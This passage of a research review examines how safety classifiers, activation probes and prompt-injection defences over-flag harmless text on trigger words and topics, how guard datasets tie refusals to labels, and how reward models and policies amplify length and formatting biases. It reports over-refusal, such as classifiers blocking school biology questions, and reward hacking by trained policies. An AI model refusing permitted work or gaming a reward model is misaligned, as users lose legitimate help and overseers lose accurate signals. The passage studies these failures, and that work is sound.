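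The effects are much larger in language models that developers have trained to resist prompt injection. These models are not classifiers, but they make the same decision when they refuse a text. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) tested two such defences on 61 harmless samples. Models with the first, StruQ, refused 70–71% of them, including documentation on how to "ignore whitespace differences" when comparing files and an instruction to "override default timeout values". Models with the second, SecAlign, refused only 3.3–6.7% of ordinary samples with trigger words, but 45–65% when the text was also about security. SecAlign's training data had included harmless security documentation, marked as safe, to prevent this. *The Autonomy Tax* concludes that the models had learned to react to trigger words combined with a security topic. With so few samples the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap between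 ordinary and security-related samples is too wide to be noise.

### Classifiers that read a model's activations

Running a second language model over every message is expensive, so some developers use a cheaper classifier called a probe, which reuses the chatbot's own computations. As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and the probe is a small classifier trained on these. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes the saving from this reuse as central to proposals for cheap misuse detection.

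Activations contain information about what a text means, so a probe might be able to classify a text by its meaning rather than by alarming words. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training probes on the final-layer activations of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, each on one collection of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same two collections.

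A much cruder classifier nearly matched them. Naive Bayes, which only counts words and short sequences of words, scored between 84% and 100%, and mostly above 95%. That proves the collections are easy to separate by vocabulary, though not that the probes separate them that way. So Wang and colleagues changed the prompts:

1. GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless and kept the grammar and length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified 63% to 92% of these rewrites as malicious.
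2. GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless rewrites so that they no longer followed the phrasing of the original instructions. False alarms fell to between 0% and 17%. For one Llama model and one collection, they fell from 79% to 4%.
3. On the harmless prompts of XSTest, the probes' false-alarm rate was 40–80%.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had mainly learned instruction format and trigger words. The second step is good evidence for format, since the content was harmless before and after. But they didn't paraphrase harmful prompts in the same way, so it isn't clear how much the probes also relied on content. Some of the rewrites were also odd. The instructions to GPT-4o asked for similar-sounding replacements, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money". The replacement is harmless, but it isn't a normal request.

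Wang and colleagues also asked the same language models directly whether prompts from four of these collections were safe, and the models answered with 96.5% to 100% accuracy. They take this to mean that the models understand harmfulness and that the probes fail to extract it. However, they tested only the original collections, which a classifier that only counts words can also separate. The harmless rewrites or XSTest would have been a more convincing test.

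*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) uses a stricter comparison, in which both prompts in a pair concern the same dangerous subject. One might ask for help deploying malware and the other for help analysing it after an attack. Language models wrote candidate pairs, and Schwarz checked 450 pairs by hand. The probes were trained on 100 harmful requests from one collection and 100 everyday requests from another, and Schwarz set each probe's threshold to catch about 95% of another set of harmful requests.

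On broad test data, the probes scored a harmful request higher than a harmless one more than 99% of the time. On the main set of 70 pairs, they still caught 94–100% of the harmful requests, but they also flagged 69–99% of the harmless ones (69 of 70 for the Llama probe).

Within a pair, though, the harmful request scored higher 83–93% of the time. The probes could often rank two requests on the same subject without being able to classify either one alone. Suppose the harmful and harmless requests score 9 and 7 for malware, and 6 and 4 for fraud. Both pairs are in the right order, but any threshold low enough to catch the harmful fraud request also flags the harmless malware request. Even with thresholds chosen on other matched pairs, the average of the two error rates was 23–33%.

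When Schwarz trained probes on matched pairs instead, the probes recovered the distinction in all three models tested, so the activations do contain the relevant information. A probe could fit the original training data without using it, because subject matter alone was enough to separate attacks from everyday requests. Classifiers based on sequences of words or characters also did worse on the matched pairs, so the problem is not specific to activations.

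Schwarz's probes rarely flagged XSTest prompts, which conflicts with Wang and colleagues' findings. The two studies summarized the activations differently and set their thresholds differently, and no experiment has established which difference matters. But a probe that passes XSTest can evidently still wrongly flag legitimate security work. For example, it may distinguish killing a process from killing a person but treat everything about malware as an attack.

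David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tried to improve probes without changing their training prompts. After the user's message, they added a short instruction asking the model to classify it. They trained each probe on the activations at the end of that instruction, then tested it on datasets it had not seen in training. They measured the area under the curve, which is the probability that a random harmful text scores above a random harmless one, as a percentage. For a Llama model, asking for the labels "malicious" and "benign" raised this probability by an average of 3.8 points. Asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" raised it by 3.6 points, while adding an unrelated fact about the ocean instead made almost no difference.

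David and Fomin argue that the gain can't come from trigger words, because it persists when the instruction contains no attack vocabulary. That rules out the words of the instruction, but alarming words in the user's message could still drive the score. They don't claim that the probe detects harmfulness itself. They also cite an earlier study by Fomin that complicates the shortcut explanation, in which classifiers lost 8 to 16 points on unseen datasets, but the dataset-specific features Fomin examined did not cause the loss.

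Developers can stop one token from deciding a verdict. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a probe developed at Anthropic that computes a raw score at every token and, during training, averages the scores over a sliding window of recent tokens. Suppose one token in a 16-token window scores +8 and the other 15 score −2. The +8 alone corresponds to a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average, about −1.4, corresponds to 20%. Averaging should help with a stray "kill", but not with a legitimate question about malware that uses technical vocabulary throughout.

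### How labels turn refusals into a shortcut

Some classifiers judge the chatbot's response as well as the user's prompt, and their training data can contain a different imbalance. Feng and colleagues counted the labels on responses to harmful prompts in two widely used datasets, WildGuardMix and GR-Train. A refusal declines the request, while a compliant response tries to answer it.

| Response to a harmful prompt | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
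|---|---|---|
| Refusal, labelled unharmful | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refusal, labelled harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Compliant, labelled unharmful | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Compliant, labelled harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |
| Total | 21,286 | 43,074 |

All 10,651 refusals in WildGuardMix are labelled unharmful, and the individual labels may well be correct. The pattern arises because developers often build such datasets by taking unharmful responses from language models trained to refuse dangerous requests and harmful responses from models without that training. Refusal wording then indicates which kind of model wrote the response, and so predicts the label.

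A classifier that labeled every refusal unharmful and every compliant response harmful, without assessing the content, would match 89% of these WildGuardMix labels and 93% of the GR-Train labels. Its 2,294 errors on WildGuardMix would all be false alarms on responses that engage with a harmful prompt but contain nothing harmful, perhaps because they answer only a safe part of it. Training rewards a classifier for getting these cases right, but they make up only 11% of the examples.

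A classifier that relies on refusal wording can also miss harmful text. Feng and colleagues found this reliance in classifiers trained on the two datasets and in others whose developers have not disclosed their training data. In the three families they tested at two sizes, the smaller version was generally more affected, with exceptions on some tests. Predictivity can't explain a difference between networks trained on the same data, so availability, meaning how easily each network can extract other features, may also matter.

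The Aegis2 dataset contains more varied safe responses. Its developers added 5,200 synthetic ones, some of which offer other help, explain why a request is dangerous or steer the conversation elsewhere. A classifier trained on them has to recognise safe responses that do not simply refuse. Feng and colleagues found that two classifiers trained on Aegis2 or data derived from it relied on refusal wording much less than those trained on WildGuardMix or GR-Train. This fits the label-count explanation, but the classifiers were also built on different language models. Training the same model on each kind of data would be a cleaner test.

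### False alarms in deployed classifiers

False-alarm rates on XSTest or matched pairs do not predict how often ordinary users encounter one, because researchers chose those prompts to be difficult. In a trial that ran in the background on real traffic, Cunningham and colleagues' system for detecting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons flagged 0.05% of the traffic, compared with 0.38% for Anthropic's previous system. The 0.05% includes justified flags, so false alarms affected at most one in 2,000 exchanges.

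Claude Fable 5 came with much broader classifiers five months later. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on some probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and that it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A new cybersecurity classifier, introduced at the end of June, flagged harmless coding and debugging requests even more often.

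The unsigned *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small outside test, found that the verdict depended strongly on subject. It put 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, 15 from each of eight subjects, to the launch version of Fable 5. The classifiers blocked 43, while the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

| Subject | Blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
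| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One blocked question asked about natural selection in giraffes. The classifier blocked school biology questions at a higher rate than virology questions. The test's write-up treats this as a sign that the classifier can't tell coursework from research, but the difference was four questions and could be chance. Anthropic had also chosen to block almost all biology queries at launch, so blocking the giraffe question fit its policy. The chemistry results are harder to explain that way, since one blocked question asked how many phases can coexist in a mixture of three components.

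Even after the 85% cut that followed retraining in August, roughly one in seven biology queries would still go to the less capable model if people kept asking similar questions. Some of those blocks are intentional, because Anthropic still withholds Fable 5's help with virology, toxicology and molecular design. By September, an Anthropic help page listed biology among the three categories with the lowest false-alarm rates. That ranking depends on what Anthropic intends to block, which includes legitimate questions from virologists.

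Verdicts on cybersecurity requests also depend on the rules. *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic's newest safeguards raise 60% fewer false alarms, partly because users may now ask the model to find software vulnerabilities, though not to develop ways of exploiting them. Some of the improvement therefore comes from allowing requests that the old rules prohibited, which doesn't require the classifiers to read text any better. Anthropic also chose a wider safety margin for this model because of the model's greater hacking ability, and expects the classifiers to keep blocking some harmless uses.

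## How does a weak pattern in the data become a strong preference?

In ordinary preference data, the longer response wins only slightly more often than the shorter one, yet reward models trained on such data can end up scoring answers largely by length. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) documented this on three open datasets that were popular at the time. In WebGPT, people compared answers to open-ended questions. In Stack, upvotes on technical forums determined which answer was preferred. In RLCD, a language model wrote both responses under different prompts, one of which might ask for unhelpful output, and the label came from the prompt, without anyone judging the responses.

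| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response is chosen | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between being longer and being chosen | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Accuracy of the trained reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| The same, after balancing the data by length | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |

The correlation with being chosen is the percentage on another scale (twice the share, minus one). The correlation with reward is an average over sets of eight answers that one policy gave to the same prompt. In every column, the correlation with reward is several times larger than the correlation with being chosen, and it is largest for WebGPT, where the imbalance is smallest.

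To test where the correlation came from, Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until long and short responses won equally often at every size of length difference, then retrained. On Stack, the correlation disappeared, so the original model's preference for length came mostly from the imbalance. Accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%, still well above chance, so the retrained model had learned something other than length. On WebGPT, the correlation also disappeared, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely above chance, which suggests that the original model had learned little besides length. On RLCD, balancing barely changed the correlation, and nobody has explained why.

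### What the loss does with an imbalance

A very simple reward model can reproduce the amplification. Suppose it gives the longer response in each pair a score of w and the shorter one 0, and training can change only w. In 1,000 pairs with WebGPT's proportions, the longer response wins 557 times and the shorter one 443 times.

1. Training starts at w = 0, where the Bradley–Terry formula gives either response a probability of 0.5.
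2. Each pair moves w in proportion to the probability that the model gave to the wrong response. The 557 pairs raise w with a force of 1 − σ(w) each, and the 443 pairs lower it with a force of σ(w) each. The net force is 557 − 1,000σ(w), which is 57 at the start.
3. As w rises, the net force shrinks. It reaches zero when σ(w) = 0.557, which happens at w ≈ 0.23.

So far the model has not exaggerated the raters' preference, since it correctly gives the longer response a 55.7% chance of winning. The average loss has fallen only from 0.693 to 0.687. But the model ranks the longer response first in all 1,000 pairs, although the raters chose the shorter one in 443 of them, and the correlation between length and score is now perfect. Training has averaged out the raters' inconsistency and kept their overall tendency. Best-of-n selection uses only the ranking of the scores, so it turns a 56% tendency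 into a rule of always choosing the longer response.

A real network also learns something about content, which weakens the effect. If length and content contributed independently to the score, length's share of the variation in reward would be the square of its correlation with reward. For WebGPT that is 0.72², or about half. Length's share could be that large because the model weights length heavily or because it learned little else, and the second explanation seems to fit WebGPT. Its reward model was only 6 points more accurate than the rule "pick the longer one", whereas the RLCD model beat that rule by 17 points.

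A feature's weight grows large when the data contain no counterexamples. If the longer response won all 1,000 pairs, the net force on w would be 1,000(1 − σ(w)), which never reaches zero, so w would keep rising until training stopped. A dataset in which the longer response wins 56% of pairs overall can contain subsets in which it always wins, and a network that can distinguish those subsets can learn a large weight on length within them.

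Singhal and colleagues tracked the score gap within each training pair over time. Most gaps stayed near zero. When the model strongly favored one response, it was the longer one, including in most of its confident mistakes. The researchers suspect that training is dominated by a small set of easy pairs in which the longer response is the preferred one. Their test supports this only partly. When they retrained on about half of the data, keeping the low-confidence pairs, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.55 to 0.31 on Stack but only from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT.

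Reinforcement learning amplified the preference for longer answers. On WebGPT, the policy's average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens. Comparing only answers of similar length removed 98% of the gain in reward on WebGPT, 73% on RLCD and 47% on Stack.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a longer target length. On WebGPT, LLM judges preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the real reward model. Any preference the judges have for length can't fully explain this result, because picking the longest of eight ordinary answers produced longer text than the formula did but won only 48% of comparisons.

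### A few hundred unopposed pairs

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) deliberately created the no-counterexample case in *From Lists to Emojis*. They removed every example containing bold type or lists from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored several responses to each prompt. They then added a small number of new pairs, each made up of a formatted response and the same response with the formatting stripped out, and labelled the formatted version as chosen.

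They trained reward models on these mixtures and tested them on 200 similar pairs for each kind of formatting. A model unaffected by formatting should score the formatted version higher about half the time.

| Biased pairs added, as a share of the data | Prefers bold version | Prefers list version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
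| 1.40% | not given | 79.5% |

The added pairs made up only 0.70% of the data, a few hundred pairs, but they supplied all the evidence about formatting. A pair changes the weight on bold type only if its two responses differ in bold type, and Zhang and colleagues had deleted every other pair that did. Content couldn't explain the labels either, because both responses in each added pair had the same content. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that 0.7% of biased pairs would overwhelm a normal dataset in which bold answers also lose. It does apply to any feature that is rare in the data and wins whenever it appears.

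Zhang and colleagues also interpret the 57.5% result for bold type, obtained without any biased pairs, as a remaining bias. With 200 test pairs, that result is only just outside the range expected by chance.

One experiment tested whether selecting answers by reward would exploit the bias. A Llama 3 model wrote up to 256 answers per prompt, and only the answer that scored highest under a reward model biased toward both bold type and lists was kept. The share of answers with bold type rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%.

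Training had a larger effect. One method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the policy on preference pairs rather than on scores. Each pair contained the answers that the reward model scored highest and lowest out of five. In the offline version, all the answers came from the starting model. In the iterative version, the policy wrote new answers in each of three rounds, using the same total number of prompts as the offline version. A third run used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

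| Policy | Answers with bold type | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |

The gap between offline and iterative DPO probably arose because the starting model almost never used bold type, which left the reward model few bold answers to favour. After one round the policy used bold more often, so the reward model had more bold answers to favour in the next. Meanwhile, the iterative policy's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a popular benchmark, rose from 10% to 33%, so a developer watching only that number would have seen an improvement and no sign of the formatting change.

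The reward model in these runs was trained on data with 2.1% biased pairs in total, not under 1%. There was also no control run with the same online training and the unbiased reward model. A published policy with the same starting model and training recipe, but an ordinary reward model, used bold type in 41.5% of its answers, so ordinary preference data can evidently lead to frequent bold type even when no one has added biased pairs.

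### The direction depends on the prompt

An overall imbalance can also hide patterns that point in opposite directions. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) used a language model to propose surface features as short programs that return true or false for a text, such as "contains more than three bullet points". It ran these programs separately on each of RewardBench 2's six subsets and kept the features whose link with the label held up on data set aside for checking.

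An odds ratio measures the link by comparing the odds of being chosen for responses with and without a feature. These odds are the number of chosen responses divided by the number of rejected ones. In the Safety subset, 89% of responses with apologetic words such as "sorry" are the chosen ones, so their odds are about 8 to 1. The odds ratio is 25.5, so the odds for responses without such words are 8 divided by 25.5, or about 0.3 to 1, which is a 24% chance of being chosen. A ratio of 1 would mean that the odds are the same with or without the feature.

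| Subset | Feature of the response | Marks it as | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | rejected | 6.39 |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | rejected | 6.11 |
| Focus | Three or more bold passages | rejected | 3.50 |
| Safety | Apologetic words | chosen | 25.5 |
| Safety | Eight or more line breaks | rejected | 2.01 |
| Factuality | Markdown headings | chosen | 2.83 |
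| Math | The phrase "step by step" | chosen | 3.75 |

Headings count in a response's favour in the Factuality subset, while bold type and bullet points count against it in the Focus subset. A reward model with one fixed bonus for formatting would gain on one subset and lose on the other, but a network that recognises the kind of prompt can fit both. Suppose the longer response wins 80% of the time on how-to requests and 20% of the time on simple factual questions. In an even mixture it wins half the time, and a developer who checked only the average would conclude that length didn't matter.

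The largest odds ratios should be read with care. Ravuru and Srivastava report an odds ratio of 161 for refusals of prompts that involve personal information, where nearly every matching response was the chosen one. Refusing is probably the right answer to many of those prompts, so the effect of the wording is hard to separate from the effect of correct behaviour, as with refusal labels in safety-classifier data. The odds ratio of 6.39 for length in Focus also needs care, because most responses there are long. Long responses are rejected 82% of the time, only a little above the overall rate of roughly three in four. Being short is more informative, because it lowers the chance of rejection to about 42%.

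RewardBench 2 is also a test set, and Ravuru and Srivastava ran no reward model on it. Their work on sentence pairs shows that a model may not use every feature that predicts the label. They tested two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on ten such features. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. Neither relied on the feature with the highest odds ratio, 10.01, which appeared in only about 1% of the relevant examples.

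### Human raters, AI raters and AI writers

*ODIN Disentangled Reward Mitigates Hacking in RLHF* (2024) attributes the growth in answer length largely to human raters who prefer longer answers. The WebGPT figures offer limited support for this. But in Bharadwaj and colleagues' controlled pairs, people chose the longer version only a third of the time, so some of the apparent preference for length in natural data must come from longer answers containing more content.

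Zhang and colleagues compared how often features appear in preferred and unpreferred responses. The ratio of the two frequencies is a rough measure of the imbalance in each dataset.

| Dataset | Who chose | Length | Bold type | Lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Arena | People | 1.20 | 1.68 | 1.23 |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 1.36 | 2.55 | 1.24 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4, scoring four named qualities | 1.13 | 1.20 | 1.24 |

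They conclude that GPT-4's preferences are typically stronger than people's. That holds for length and bold type in AlpacaEval, but the imbalance for lists is nearly the same everywhere, and in UltraFeedback GPT-4's preferences were weaker than the human raters'. This may be partly because GPT-4 was asked for separate scores on qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. The datasets also contain different responses. AlpacaEval compares hundreds of models' answers with GPT-4's own, so if strong models use more bold type and win on merit, bold type will look popular whoever is judging.

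Pairs that differ only in formatting avoid this problem. GPT-4 Turbo chose the bold version in 80% of such pairs, declared a tie in 19% and chose the plain version in 1%. This is good evidence of a real bias in an AI rater, though GPT-4 Turbo is now an old model. Zhang and colleagues didn't show the same pairs to human raters.

A pattern in preference data can come from how the responses were written as well as from how they were labeled. RLCD has the largest length imbalance of Singhal and colleagues' three datasets, although no person or model rated its responses. Its imbalance reflects how a language model writes when a prompt asks it to be more or less helpful. If the better responses were also reliably longer, replacing AI raters with people would not remove such a pattern.

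### What preference data cannot identify

Suppose raters choose the longer answer in 60% of pairs. They may have wanted the extra information, or they may have skimmed and taken length as a sign of effort. More pairs of the same kind won't show which. Telling the two apart requires pairs in which the longer answer isn't the more informative one, as with the answers about autumn leaves.

Even those pairs can't show whether a bonus for bold type is a mistake, because that depends on what the score is supposed to measure. If people pick the bold version of an otherwise identical answer, a reward model that gives it a bonus is predicting their choices correctly. The bold type may help a reader find the dose on a medicine label, or it may only make a poor answer look organised. The Bradley–Terry loss is the same in both cases, and so is the reward model that minimises it. No amount of preference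 data can settle the question, because someone has to choose the standard that the score should reflect.

Ravuru and Srivastava found that in film reviews, words such as "superb" and "excellent" predict a positive label with an odds ratio of about 5.3. In their sentence pairs, negation words predict "contradiction" with a ratio of only 2.9. Negation is the worse shortcut despite its lower ratio, because a sentence can contain "not" without contradicting anything, whereas praise is what a sentiment classifier should detect.

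To tell the cases apart, the researchers made counterfactual pairs by having one language model remove the feature from each text and a second check that the correct label still held. Removing negation lowered the predicted probability of contradiction by about 8 percentage points. Removing the sentiment words while keeping the sentiment changed the prediction by less than 1 point on average. The method works, but it depends on a judgement from outside the dataset about which edits should leave the label unchanged.

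### A case where content drove the change

Small, consistent sets of pairs can teach a reward model to prefer bold type, but surface form may not explain every sudden change in a reward model. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) helps check this by testing reward models for emergent misalignment, in which a model learns harmful behaviour in one narrow area and then shows it in unrelated ones.

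The researchers further trained two strong reward models, including the Skywork model that scores triple-spaced text higher, each on 1,000 pairs of medical or financial advice. In every pair, the harmful answer was the chosen one. For example, a parent asks what to do after a two-year-old's first seizure with a fever, and the chosen answer says there is usually no need to rush to the emergency department. They then tested the models on 799 pairs from eight areas of advice. A different language model wrote these pairs, so the reward models couldn't identify the harmful answer by the style of the model that wrote the training pairs.

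Before this training, the Skywork Llama model never preferred the harmful answer. Afterwards, it preferred it in 87.6% of pairs when trained on medical advice and 97.6% when trained on financial advice. Length and hedging can't explain the reversal, because the harmful answers in the training data were 6% to 9% shorter than the sound ones and contained almost the same number of hedges.

As a control, Puri and Prakash trained the same model on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the politer one was chosen. The chosen answers were 29% longer and had 37% more hedges, and 41% of them contained an exclamation mark, compared with none of the rejected answers. This model preferred the harmful answer in only 9.5% of the test pairs. These large surface differences left the preference for sound advice mostly intact, while training on harmful content with balanced length and hedging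 reversed it.

The model may not have learned a preference about content alone, because the harmful answers also tended to be more reassuring, and reassurance is partly a matter of tone. The retrained Llama models hadn't acquired a general preference for harm, since they still scored 85% and 90% on RewardBench 2's Safety subset, down from 96%. On a set of broad open-ended questions, they preferred the harmful answer only 17% and 37% of the time.

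The result also fits the explanation that a preference can grow strong when no training pairs oppose it. The Skywork models had originally learned from 26 million curated pairs, but the 1,000 pairs in the final stage of training all favored the same preference. Similarly, no pairs in Zhang and colleagues' filtered data opposed the preference for bold type. So the weakness isn't limited to surface features.

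Surface features may nevertheless gain influence as a side effect of unrelated training. The original model scored sound advice above harmful advice by an average of 37 points. The politeness training, which had nothing to do with harm, cut that lead to 3 points. It also made the model's scores more sensitive to hedging, and the harmful answers in the test contained more hedges than the sound ones. A bonus for hedging that was too small to overcome the original lead could now put a harmful answer ahead, and Puri and Prakash suggest that this may account for the 9.5%.

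## Why does a network prefer one predictive feature over another?

When every chosen answer is both longer and more accurate than the rejected one, either feature predicts the label, so the labels alone don't determine which one a network will use. Networks tend to rely on whichever feature is easier to extract, sometimes even when the harder one is more reliable.

### Two hidden features

Hermann and colleagues studied this with artificial datasets in which they could set predictivity and availability separately. Each example has a label, +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers, a core feature and a shortcut feature. The core feature predicts the label at least as well, but the shortcut feature is easier to extract. Each number follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on μ for positive examples and on −μ for negative ones. Someone who guessed the label from the sign of one number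 would be right with probability

predictivity = Φ(μ),

where Φ(μ) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below μ. A feature with μ = 0 is useless (0.50), while μ = 1.04 gives a predictivity of 0.85 and μ = 1.28 gives 0.90.

The network receives the hidden numbers only in mixed form, as a list of 100 numbers, and the way they are mixed sets the availability of each. Amplification multiplies a feature's contribution to the input by a constant, to represent a feature that varies over a wide range or appears in many places at once. Nesting passes a feature through one or more layers of a random network before adding it to the input, so the network being trained can recover the feature only by undoing those layers.

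To measure reliance, Hermann and colleagues had each trained network classify a grid of 900 combinations of the two features, many of them with the features in conflict. Reliance is +1 if the decisions follow only the shortcut feature and −1 if they follow only the core feature. The best possible classifier also makes some use of the shortcut feature. With predictivities of 0.85 and 0.90 and the correlation of 0.6 used in the experiments, it weights the core feature about 2.5 times as heavily as the shortcut feature. The researchers therefore computed the reliance of that optimal classifier and subtracted it:

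shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier.

The researchers trained networks on 3,200 examples at a time. When both features had a predictivity of 0.90, networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut feature even when it was less predictive. When the shortcut feature had a predictivity of 0.85 and was amplified 64 times as much as the core feature, the bias grew as the researchers added layers to the network. Networks also favoured the feature hidden behind fewer layers of nesting.

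The shortcut bias was also larger in networks with a nonlinear function between layers, either ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero) or tanh, than in otherwise identical linear networks. Networks usually include such a function. Without one, any number of layers amounts to a single weighted sum of the inputs.

### Object size and backgrounds

In pictures, a feature can be more available simply because it covers more of the image. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square on each image and used their colours as the shortcut and core features. They trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, from scratch on these images. When the two shapes were equally predictive, the bias towards the circle rose with its relative size. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the classifier was biased towards it even if it was less predictive.

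Waterbirds is a more realistic test, in which a classifier has to tell land birds from waterbirds in photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The bird itself matched the label 99% of the time, and the researchers varied how often the background did. As the background became more predictive, accuracy fell sharply on pictures where bird and background disagreed, and much more than an optimal classifier's would. The same happened with photographs of celebrities, where the classifier had to predict whether people had labelled a face "attractive" and the other feature was a smile.

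That result alone is weak evidence for availability, because the researchers infer that the background is more available from the classifier's reliance on it, and that reliance is what availability is supposed to explain. Their next experiment avoids this circular reasoning. They enlarged the bird, removed patches of background or turned the background grey, without changing how often the kind of background matched the label. Each change improved accuracy on the conflicting pictures. Backgrounds also influenced a larger classifier already trained on ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, although this earlier training seemed to help.

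### The product rule

Hermann and colleagues also derived a rule for how predictivity and availability trade off. They analysed a network with one hidden layer using the neural tangent kernel, which approximates the training of a very wide network by a simpler calculation with a known solution. They measured a feature's influence by how much a slight rescaling of that feature changes the learned function.

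In the linear case, the approximated solution has only one possible shape. Rescaling a feature changes its overall height, which the measure ignores, so neither feature has more influence than the other, whatever their availabilities. The ReLU case allows two shapes, and rescaling a feature changes the balance between them. Write a₁ and a₂ for the availabilities. The difference in influence first appears in the ninth derivative, where it equals

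5670 · (a₁a₂μ₁μ₂)⁸ · (a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²) / (a₁²μ₁² + a₂²μ₂²)⁹.

Only the bracket with the minus sign can be negative, so the feature with the larger product a·μ has more influence. If two features are equally predictive, the more available one always has more influence.

At equal availability, a core feature with a predictivity of 0.90 and a shortcut feature with 0.85 have products of 1.28 and 1.04, so the core feature has more influence. If the shortcut feature is 1.3 times as available, its product rises to 1.35 and it has more influence than the core feature. The crossover is the ratio of the two original products, which is about 1.24. The table gives the crossover for weaker features against the same core feature. The fourth row uses the share of WebGPT pairs in which the longer answer won as the weaker feature's predictivity.

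| Predictivity of the weaker feature | μ | Relative availability at which it overtakes a feature with 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1.04 | 1.24 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 1.9 |
| 0.60 | 0.25 | 5.1 |
| 0.557 | 0.14 | 8.9 |
| 0.50 | 0 | never |

The derivation of this rule assumes a network with a single, extremely wide hidden layer and approximates the ReLU kernel with a simple quadratic function. It covers amplification but not nesting. It also assumes that the examples of each class cluster tightly around their average, which fits badly with a predictivity of 0.90, where one example in ten falls on the wrong side of zero. The numbers in the table illustrate the rule and shouldn't be read as predictions for a real network. The theorem gives the direction of the bias but not its size, since the first eight derivatives show no difference. The experiments are better evidence that availability can outweigh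 predictivity.

### Reliable features that lose to easy ones

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, had already found a case of this by varying a feature's complexity. Their inputs were strings of 32 zeros and ones. The first 16 digits carried an easy feature, which a single weighted sum can extract. The other 16 carried a hard feature based on parity (whether a count of ones is odd or even). Parity is hard to learn because flipping any relevant digit reverses the answer, so no digit is informative by itself.

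Hermann and Lampinen kept the hard feature's predictivity at 0.9 and varied the easy feature's. When the easy feature was barely predictive, the networks relied on the hard one. At a predictivity of 0.8, the easy feature already had more influence, even though it was still less reliable. To measure each feature's influence, the researchers tested it while making the other uninformative.

Unlike the Waterbirds result, their image experiments measured availability before training. Each image showed a coloured, textured shape. Simple decoders trained to read these properties from networks with random weights recovered colour most accurately, then shape, then texture. When the researchers trained the networks on labels that two of these features predicted equally well, colour dominated shape, and shape dominated texture. In some cases, training made the dominated feature harder to decode than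 before, even though that feature predicted the label perfectly.

Networks tend to prefer simpler features, which researchers call simplicity bias. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, define a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary that best separates the classes. One piece is enough if all positive examples lie above zero and all negative ones below, while classes that alternate in seven bands need six. They combined one simple feature that was right 95% of the time with many seven-band features that were each right 100% of the time. The trained networks used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on new data. When the researchers removed that feature, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the bands and scored 100%.

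The networks in that experiment fitted more than 98% of their training examples, though the simple feature could account for only about 95%. They must have memorised many of the exceptions instead of learning the bands. Shah and colleagues tried different learning rates and other training settings, but none fixed the problem.

They also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden ReLU layer. When a one-cut feature and a three-band feature both predicted the label perfectly, training gave the one-cut feature a weight roughly √d times as large as the other's, where d is the number of inputs, and barely changed the three-band feature's weight. In a test with images, each picture had a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck. Several standard networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could tell the photographs apart with 95.4% accuracy when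 given only the photographs.

These results are more extreme than Hermann and Lampinen's, where reliance shifted gradually. A stack of seven alternating bands is also not much like a property of text. Researchers don't agree on what makes a feature simple. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) gives a rigorous definition based on whether a few weighted sums of the input are enough to compute the feature. None of these definitions directly shows whether "the explanation is correct" is simpler than "the answer has bullet points".

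### How one feature starves another

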